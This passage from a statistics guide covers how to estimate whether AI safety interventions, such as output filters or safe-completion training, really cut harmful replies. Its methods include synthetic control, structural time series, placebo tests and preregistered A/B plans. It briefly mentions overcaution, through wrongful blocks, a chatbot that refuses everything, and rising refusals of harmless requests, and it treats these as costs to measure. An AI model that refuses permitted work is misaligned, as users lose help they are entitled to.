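With two comparison series, the developer can sometimes assume that the treated group's drift would have been between theirs. For example, one product might attract more misuse than the treated product and another less. If their rates fell by 30% and 20%, the treated product's rate after the launch would have been between 28 and 32 without the intervention. An observed rate of 24 would then mean that the intervention cut the rate by 14% to 25%.

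### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single untreated group moves in parallel with the treated group, but a weighted average of several does. *Synthetic control* chooses the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so that this average matches the treated group before the launch. The same weighted average after the launch is the estimated baseline.

In this example, a chatbot gets a filter in one region before month 4. Rates are per 100,000 conversations.

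| Region | Weight | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | n/a | 30 | 31 | 32 | 25.5 |
| A | 0.75 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| B | 0.25 | 60 | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Synthetic | n/a | 30 | 31 | 32 | 34 |

The estimated effect ratio is 25.5 / 34, a 25% cut. Additive difference-in-differences against the simple average of the three regions gives only an 8% cut, because that average was falling while the treated region's rate was rising.

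Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, applied the method to a tobacco-control programme that California began in 1988. They estimated that by 2000 the programme had lowered annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person.

The method works poorly when the treated group's failure rate is outside the range of the comparison groups' rates. If the treated product has 40 failures per 100,000 and no comparison product has more than 20, no weighted average of the comparison products can reach 40. The developer can divide each series by its own average before the launch, but that assumes drift multiplies failure rates rather than adding to them. The textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* adds that the weights can be hard to justify from what is known about the comparison groups. In the example, nothing about the regions explains why A should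 count three times as much as B.

A close match can also happen by chance. With 20 candidate regions and eight months of data, some set of weights will probably reproduce even the random ups and downs of the treated series, and then predict badly. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) proposes principles for preventing this over-fitting. One check is to choose the weights using only the early months and see how well they predict the last few before the launch. The three months in the table are far too few for this check.

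To judge whether chance could explain the result, the developer runs a *placebo test* on every untreated region. This means pretending that the region received the filter, building a synthetic version of it from the other untreated regions, and dividing the gap after the launch by the typical gap before it. If the treated region's ratio is the largest of ten, the p-value is 1 in 10. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 comparison regions, and the three in the example could never give a p-value below 25%. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2007), the working-paper version of the California study, claims that the method allows informative inference with any number of comparison units, which is hard to accept when a developer has only three.

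The test also assumes that the regions are about equally noisy. Failures are rare, so a small region may have a large gap by chance and make a real effect elsewhere look ordinary. A tutorial on the California data, *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, re-estimates the effect with one comparison state left out at a time, which shows whether the estimate depends on a single state's drift.

### Bayesian structural time series

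Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, drop the restrictions on the weights and add a trend that can change over time. The model has a *state* part, which follows the treated series' own level and slope, and a *regression* part, which uses the comparison series:

y(t) = μ(t) + β1 × x1(t) + β2 × x2(t) + … + e(t)

μ(t + 1) = μ(t) + δ(t) + u(t)

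δ(t + 1) = δ(t) + v(t)

For failure rates, y would usually be the logarithm of the treated rate and each x the logarithm of a comparison rate. The level μ and slope δ can shift slightly each week through the random terms u and v. Each β sets how strongly the treated series follows one comparison series, and e is the remaining noise. With only one comparison series, β fixed at 1, and μ held constant, the model reduces to difference-in-differences on the ratio scale.

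The developer fits the model to the weeks before the launch. For the weeks after it, the model predicts the baseline from the comparison series' actual values. The estimated effect in each week is the observed rate minus the predicted rate. To choose among many comparison series, Brodersen and colleagues use a *spike-and-slab prior*, which gives each β some probability of being exactly zero. The prediction averages over many sets of comparison series, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a single set.

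The team, all at Google, tested the method on an advertising campaign that ran for six weeks in 95 of 190 US markets, chosen at random. They could therefore compare the method's estimates with those from an ordinary analysis of the experiment.

| Method | Extra visits to the advertiser's site | Increase, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the randomised experiment | 84,700 | 19% to 22% |
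| Structural model, untreated markets as comparison | 88,400 | 22% (13% to 30%) |
| Structural model, industry-related searches as comparison | 85,900 | 21% (12% to 30%) |

In the untreated markets, where the campaign should have had no effect, the model estimated a 2% increase, with an interval from −6% to 10%. A developer with a second, unrelated series can check a comparison series for contamination in the same way.

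One campaign is too little evidence for Brodersen and colleagues' conclusion that the model effectively removed the need for the experiment. The model's intervals are about six times as wide as the experiment's, so it would probably not have detected an effect of 5%. The industry searches also did not predict a spike in visits that appeared in both treated and untreated markets two weeks before the campaign. If the spike had come during the campaign, the model would have counted it as part of the effect.

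This method is better than simple difference-in-differences when the developer has a long history, several loosely related series and an effect that changes over time. It also accounts for autocorrelation, unlike basic difference-in-differences regressions. With a short history and one comparison, the data provide little information about β or how much the trend can drift, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. Predictions get worse if the relationship between the series changes. In one of the paper's simulations, that relationship became more volatile 90 days after the launch, and the estimates became considerably less reliable. A new model release in only one of two products could have this effect.

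The noise terms follow normal distributions, which suit weekly failure counts in the thousands better than counts around five. *A fully Bayesian causal factor model to evaluate England's Hepatitis C peer support program* (Schmidt, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a related model for counts and applies it to 22 regional health networks, which hired support workers at different times according to how ready and willing they were. The results indicated that the workers helped find more people with hepatitis C. In the paper's simulations, ignoring how units came to adopt an intervention could make the uncertainty intervals unreliable. Developers face a similar problem if the product teams most worried about failures adopt a filter first.

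### OpenAI's safe-completions comparisons

A developer may want to use an older model as the comparison for a new one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how many differences such a comparison can mix together. OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning model, o3, to either comply with a request or refuse it. For GPT-5, it introduced *safe-completion* training, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. The paper compares the two approaches in a pair of production models and in a controlled pair built for the experiment.

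| | Controlled pair | Production pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two versions of a model similar to o4-mini | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
| Held fixed | Prompts, grading, architecture, pretraining data, other post-training | Prompts and grading |
| Changed | Safety training | Safety training, architecture, training data, overall capability |
| Responses people rated safe | 87% to 90% | 85% to 90% |
| Rise in average safety score (0 to 3) | 0.06 | 0.13 |
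| Fall in responses rated clearly unsafe | 33% | 50% |

The human ratings cover 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. A model also graded responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. On prompts with clearly malicious intent, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses 10 percentage points more often than o3, the other model in the production pair, while the two models in the controlled pair scored about the same. On *dual-use* prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, safety improved in both pairs, by 9 points in the production pair. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, safety improved only in the production pair.

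About half of the production gain in the average human score also appeared when only the safety training changed. The same training may work better on a stronger model, as Yuan and colleagues suspect, so this result doesn't show that safety training caused half of GPT-5's improvement. The controlled pair gives good evidence that the training helps with dual-use requests, but little reason to credit the training alone with the gain on malicious ones.

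Differences between the users of o3 and GPT-5 cannot explain any of these results, because both models in each pair answered the same prompts. "Production" refers to the models, not to failure rates in live traffic. The prompts are all safety-related, so the percentages do not measure failure rates in ordinary use.

That explanation would be possible if the comparison used live failure rates. People who choose a slower reasoning model may ask more technical questions, including more dual-use ones, and that alone could make one model's failure rate higher. Difference-in-differences can remove a constant gap between two groups of users, but it needs a failure rate for each group before the launch, and a new model has none. The developer would have to track users instead of models, comparing those it moved from o3 to GPT-5 with those who stayed on an unchanged model throughout. If users chose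 when to move, those who moved may already have been changing how they used the chatbot, so the trends might not be parallel.

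## Choosing a design and testing the analysis before launch

A developer can usually launch an intervention only once, so the time to choose a design is before the launch. Five questions, taken in order, narrow the choice:

1. Can the developer assign users at random?
2. Does one user's treatment affect another user's failures?
3. Can the developer switch the intervention off, and does its effect then stop?
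4. Does the intervention leave some group or type of failure untouched?
5. How many failures will the developer see?

| Answers | Design | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment possible, little interference | A/B test | Covers only the traffic of the test weeks |
| Same, but the release has to be gradual | Staged rollout in random order | Few untreated users near the end |
| Users affect each other only within an organisation | Random assignment of whole organisations | Few units, so wide intervals |
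| Users can't be split or affect each other widely; effect stops within hours | Switchback | Carryover between blocks |
| Same, but the effect takes days to stop | Withdrawal and restoration | Drift that happens to match the phases |
| No random assignment or withdrawal, but an untouched group or failure type | Difference-in-differences or synthetic control | The two series may diverge for other reasons |
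| None of these | Interrupted time series | Anything else that changed at the launch |
| Too few failures for any live design | Replay of logged requests | Users cannot react to the new replies |

If more than one row fits, the higher one is usually better because it needs fewer assumptions about drift. Mild interference is not a good reason to give up an A/B test. In the earlier example of displaced misuse, interference made a 40% reduction look like 50%, while the 28-day switchback could not distinguish a reduction of 1 failure per 100,000 from a reduction of 9 per 100,000.

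The answer to the fifth question can outweigh the answers to the others. An A/B test needs about 220 failures in the control group to reliably detect a 25% reduction in the failure rate, so a developer who expects only ten should replay requests or count a milder type of failure instead.

### Counting false alarms on past data

The developer can test the chosen analysis on old data before relying on it. For an interrupted time series, this means extending the placebo-date check to 200 past dates on which nobody launched anything. At a 5% significance level, about 10 of these dates should show a significant effect by chance.

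Suppose 30 of the 200 estimates are statistically significant. The true false positive rate is then nearer 15% than 5%, and the intervals are too narrow. If the estimates follow a normal distribution around zero, 15% of them should lie more than 1.44 real standard errors from zero. Here 15% lie more than 1.96 reported standard errors from zero, so the real standard error is about 1.96/1.44 = 1.36 times the reported one. Widening the intervals by that factor would change the simulated time series result from a 13% to 30% cut to a 10% to 33% cut. If the estimates centre on something other than zero, the method is biased, and wider intervals won't fix it.

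In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) ran a test of this kind. They took 21 years of data on women's wages in the 50 US states, invented laws that took effect in 25 random states in a random year, and estimated each law's effect on wages. The standard analysis found a significant effect for up to 45% of the invented laws because it ignored autocorrelation in wages. When the invented laws instead switched on and off in ten random years, the false-alarm rate fell to 5%.

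Bertrand and colleagues suggest comparing the real estimate with the estimates from the invented launches. The developer would call the real estimate significant at the 5% level only if at most nine of the 200 invented launches gave an estimate at least as large.

The 15% is uncertain. If the 200 tests were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 10% to 21%. But if each test uses the 12 weeks on either side of its invented date and the developer has three years of data, the dates are about five days apart, and neighbouring tests share nearly all their data. One wave of misuse could cause a dozen false alarms in a row. Only six of these 24-week windows fit into three years without overlapping. If the 200 results carry as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval runs from 3% to 38%, so the method may be fine or have a false-alarm rate well above 15%.

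Published studies have the same difficulty. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) compares a policy's launch on the social network Weibo with 19 invented launch dates, 21 days apart, using 90 days of data on each side of each date. Some of the real estimates exceed all 19 invented ones, which gives a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with 19 invented dates. But the windows overlap, and the period they cover has room for only three that do not.

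*Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026), a study of penalties for speeding, ran its analysis on 20 earlier quarters and got three significant results, again 15%. A sound method would produce three or more about 8% of the time if the quarters were independent, so this is weak evidence of a fault. The paper treats these results as reassuring because all three had the opposite sign to its main result and none survived a correction for multiple testing. But that correction assumes each p-value is accurate, so it can't show that the intervals were wide enough.

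Results from other people's data are a poor substitute for testing a method on the developer's own data. Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, tested 13 methods on more than 134,000 invented events, using economic data from US states. No method was best in every case. The choice of state mattered at least as much as the choice of method, and estimates were noisier for unusual states such as Nevada and Alaska. A developer's product might also be unusual and give noisier estimates.

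For an A/B test, the developer can test the analysis on made-up groups instead of made-up dates. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes randomly splitting the users in past logs into two groups 200 times, with no difference in what the groups had received. For one measure that passed the check, 9 of the 200 comparisons were statistically significant. In a typical product, 10% to 15% of measures failed. Another measure counted something that only 15 users had done, and it could produce only eight different p-values. Microsoft advises against relying on such measures at all, and many severe safety failures are just as rare.

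### Inserting a known effect

A method that never raises a false alarm may also miss real reductions. To check for this, the developer returns to the invented launches and deletes each failure after the launch with probability 0.25. This creates a true 25% reduction in the data, so the developer can see how often the analysis detects it, whether the estimates average 25%, and how many of the intervals include 25%.

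*Data-based RNA-seq simulations by binomial thinning* (Gerard, 2020) sets out the theory for counts of gene activity. If a count follows a Poisson distribution with mean a, and each event is kept with probability b, the new count follows a Poisson distribution with mean ab. The mean is still multiplied by b if the original counts are not Poisson. The thinned data also keep their real drift, weekly cycles and bad weeks, which a simulation from a formula would leave out. Multiplying the counts by 0.75 instead would make them vary too little. A Poisson count with mean 75 has a standard deviation of 8.7, but multiplying a Poisson count with mean 100 by 0.75 gives a standard deviation of 7.5.

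The next table shows roughly what to expect from a time series with 12 weeks before and 12 weeks after the intervention, a level change only, and weekly variation of 7%. It assumes that the true standard error is 1.36 times the reported one.

| Inserted cut | Significant with original intervals | Significant with widened intervals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5% |
| 10% | 47% | 27% |
| 25% | 99% | 96% |

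This analysis would work well for detecting a 25% cut but badly for a 10% one. The first row, the false alarm rate, has to be reported with the others because a method that raises too many false alarms also seems good at finding effects. When Bertrand and colleagues inserted a 2% rise in wages, the standard analysis detected it in 66% of simulations, but it also detected an effect in 49% of simulations that had none. *Not every gene is special*, a study of genetic data, tests for false alarms and the ability to detect effects together by shuffling the group labels and then thinning some of the counts.

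Deleting failures independently assumes that the intervention works equally well for everyone. If a filter would stop all of one user's failures and none of another's, the developer should delete either all or none of each user's failures, which gives noisier and more realistic results.

### A written plan for a new output filter

The developer should write down the main decisions before seeing any results, since each can change the answer. In the opening example, the same useful intervention appeared to cut failures by 29%, 39% or 50%, depending on the length of the periods compared. The choice of grader can matter even more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks and found that detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a model grader would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

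In the running example, the developer wants to test a filter that blocks harmful replies. The developer can assign users at random, and accounts require a phone number, so few people will switch accounts. These conditions favor an A/B test.

| Decision | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Half of all user accounts, chosen by hash |
| Primary measure | Conversations in which the user received a harmful reply, per 100,000 |
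| Grader | One fixed model version, unrelated to the filter; people check every flagged conversation without knowing its group |
| Period and analysis | Seven full days, analysed once, with intervals that allow for repeated failures by the same user |
| Stopping rule | Stop early only if a sequential test shows harm or wrongful blocks exceed 200 per 100,000 in a day |
| Cost measures | Wrongly blocked conversations, at most 50 per 100,000; delay before each reply |
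| Other changes | No changes to the model, system prompt or routing; urgent repairs go to both groups and into a log |
| Decision | Keep the filter if the whole 95% interval for the effect ratio is below 1 and wrongful blocks stay within the limit |

The grader has to be unrelated to the filter because similar models tend to miss the same failures. Suppose the grader catches 16 of every 20 failures, and the filter stops 5, all among those 16. The measured count falls from 16 to 11, a 31% cut, but the true count falls from 20 to 15, or 25%. Software removes the filter's block notices from the transcripts before anyone reads them, because the notices would reveal which group a transcript came from.

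Before the launch, the developer grades the previous week's conversations and randomly splits the users into two groups, repeating the split 200 times. With a formula that assumes failures are independent, about 21 of the 200 comparisons would show a significant difference, compared with the intended 10 or so with a formula that allows for repeated failures with the same user. To simulate an effective intervention, the developer then deletes a quarter of the failures in one group of each split. The analysis should detect the difference in about 175 of the 200 comparisons.

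Suppose reviewers confirm 408 failures in the control group and 318 in the treated group after the real test, out of 2.5 million conversations each. The effect ratio is 0.78, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.93. Allowing for the failures the grader misses, the filter prevents about 4.5 failures per 100,000 conversations. It also wrongly blocks 40 legitimate conversations per 100,000, or about nine for each failure prevented. The filter stays under the written rule. Someone who thinks nine is too many can object to the limit, but the developer chose it before the test and so couldn't have fitted it to the result.

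### Preregistration, blinding and reporting guidelines

Filing such a plan with a date stamp, usually in a public registry, is called *preregistration*. Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. For his own study of 60,112 scored responses, he registered four main hypotheses, the scoring rules and a margin of 2 percentage points within which he would treat two setups as equivalent. One prediction was that adding a second agent as a critic would make models refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rate rose only from 30.9% to 32.0%, which was not statistically significant, and he reported the prediction as unconfirmed.

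The paper also lists nine departures from the plan, four of which he later resolved by returning to it. Others remained, including a different statistical model and a configuration error that halved the planned length limit for some replies. One set of questions turned out not to test sycophancy, so he registered a replacement. He also dropped 2,000 responses because the wrong version of Gemini had produced them. Without a registered plan, readers could not have told such repairs from choices made to improve the result. To blind the model that graded the responses, software first removed signs of the setup from them. When that grader rescored about 10,900 responses to check for drift, 98.3% of its labels stayed the same. The study used benchmarks, not live traffic, and one of the six models it tested had also helped to build the software.

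The closest example from deployment is the OpenAI replay study by Williams and colleagues, who registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and then reported that the data did not support one of their main predictions. Outside safety, *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) registered three blind comparisons of AI systems that propose new materials and audited the blinding, for instance by repeating comparisons to check whether the rater made the same choice. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for business uses of AI, requires at least two blinded graders per task and counts a measure only if the graders' chance-corrected agreement reaches 0.6.

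Medicine has had reporting rules for much longer. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, give the current checklist for randomised trials, which has 30 items. Several apply directly to a test of a safety intervention:

- where readers can find the registration, protocol and statistical analysis plan
- important changes after the trial began, with reasons
- any interim analyses and rules for stopping
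- who was blinded, and how
- how many participants each group had, how many received the treatment and how many the analysis included
- other care that each group received, which for a chatbot means co-interventions
- all harms in each group
- the effect as both a difference and a ratio, with its precision.

A review of 50 evaluations found that 25 of 27 items from an earlier checklist were more completely reported in journals that endorsed it. Journals that endorse checklists may be more careful in other ways, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that the finding does not prove endorsement caused the better reporting. They also stress that the checklist measures reporting, not quality, so a developer could complete every item for a badly designed test.

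For AI, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks. Its items cover which model graded the answers, how the developer modified that model, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another grader. The standard is for tests of a model's capabilities, so it lacks the items on control groups and co-interventions needed to support a claim about deployed traffic.

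### Questions for a published claim

A reader who sees a claim that an intervention cut failures by some percentage can ask:

- **What was the failure rate, and how many failures did the company count?** A 50% cut could mean 2,000 failures falling to 1,000, or four falling to two.
- **Where did the baseline come from?** A group without the intervention in the same weeks is much better evidence than the previous month.
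- **What else changed?** The company should list other launches, new graders and shifts in who uses the product.
- **Did the same grader score both sides, without knowing which was which?** If so, how often did people check it, and did it make the same errors on both versions?
- **When did the company choose the measure and the dates?** A plan that outsiders can read, filed before the launch, is the best answer.
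- **How many interventions and measures did it try?** If it tested 20 useless filters at the 5% level, one would probably look effective.
- **How often does the same analysis find an effect when nothing has changed?**
- **What did the cut cost?** A chatbot that refuses everything has no harmful replies.
- **Where did the blocked users go?** If they moved to another account or another of the company's products, the failures may have moved with them.
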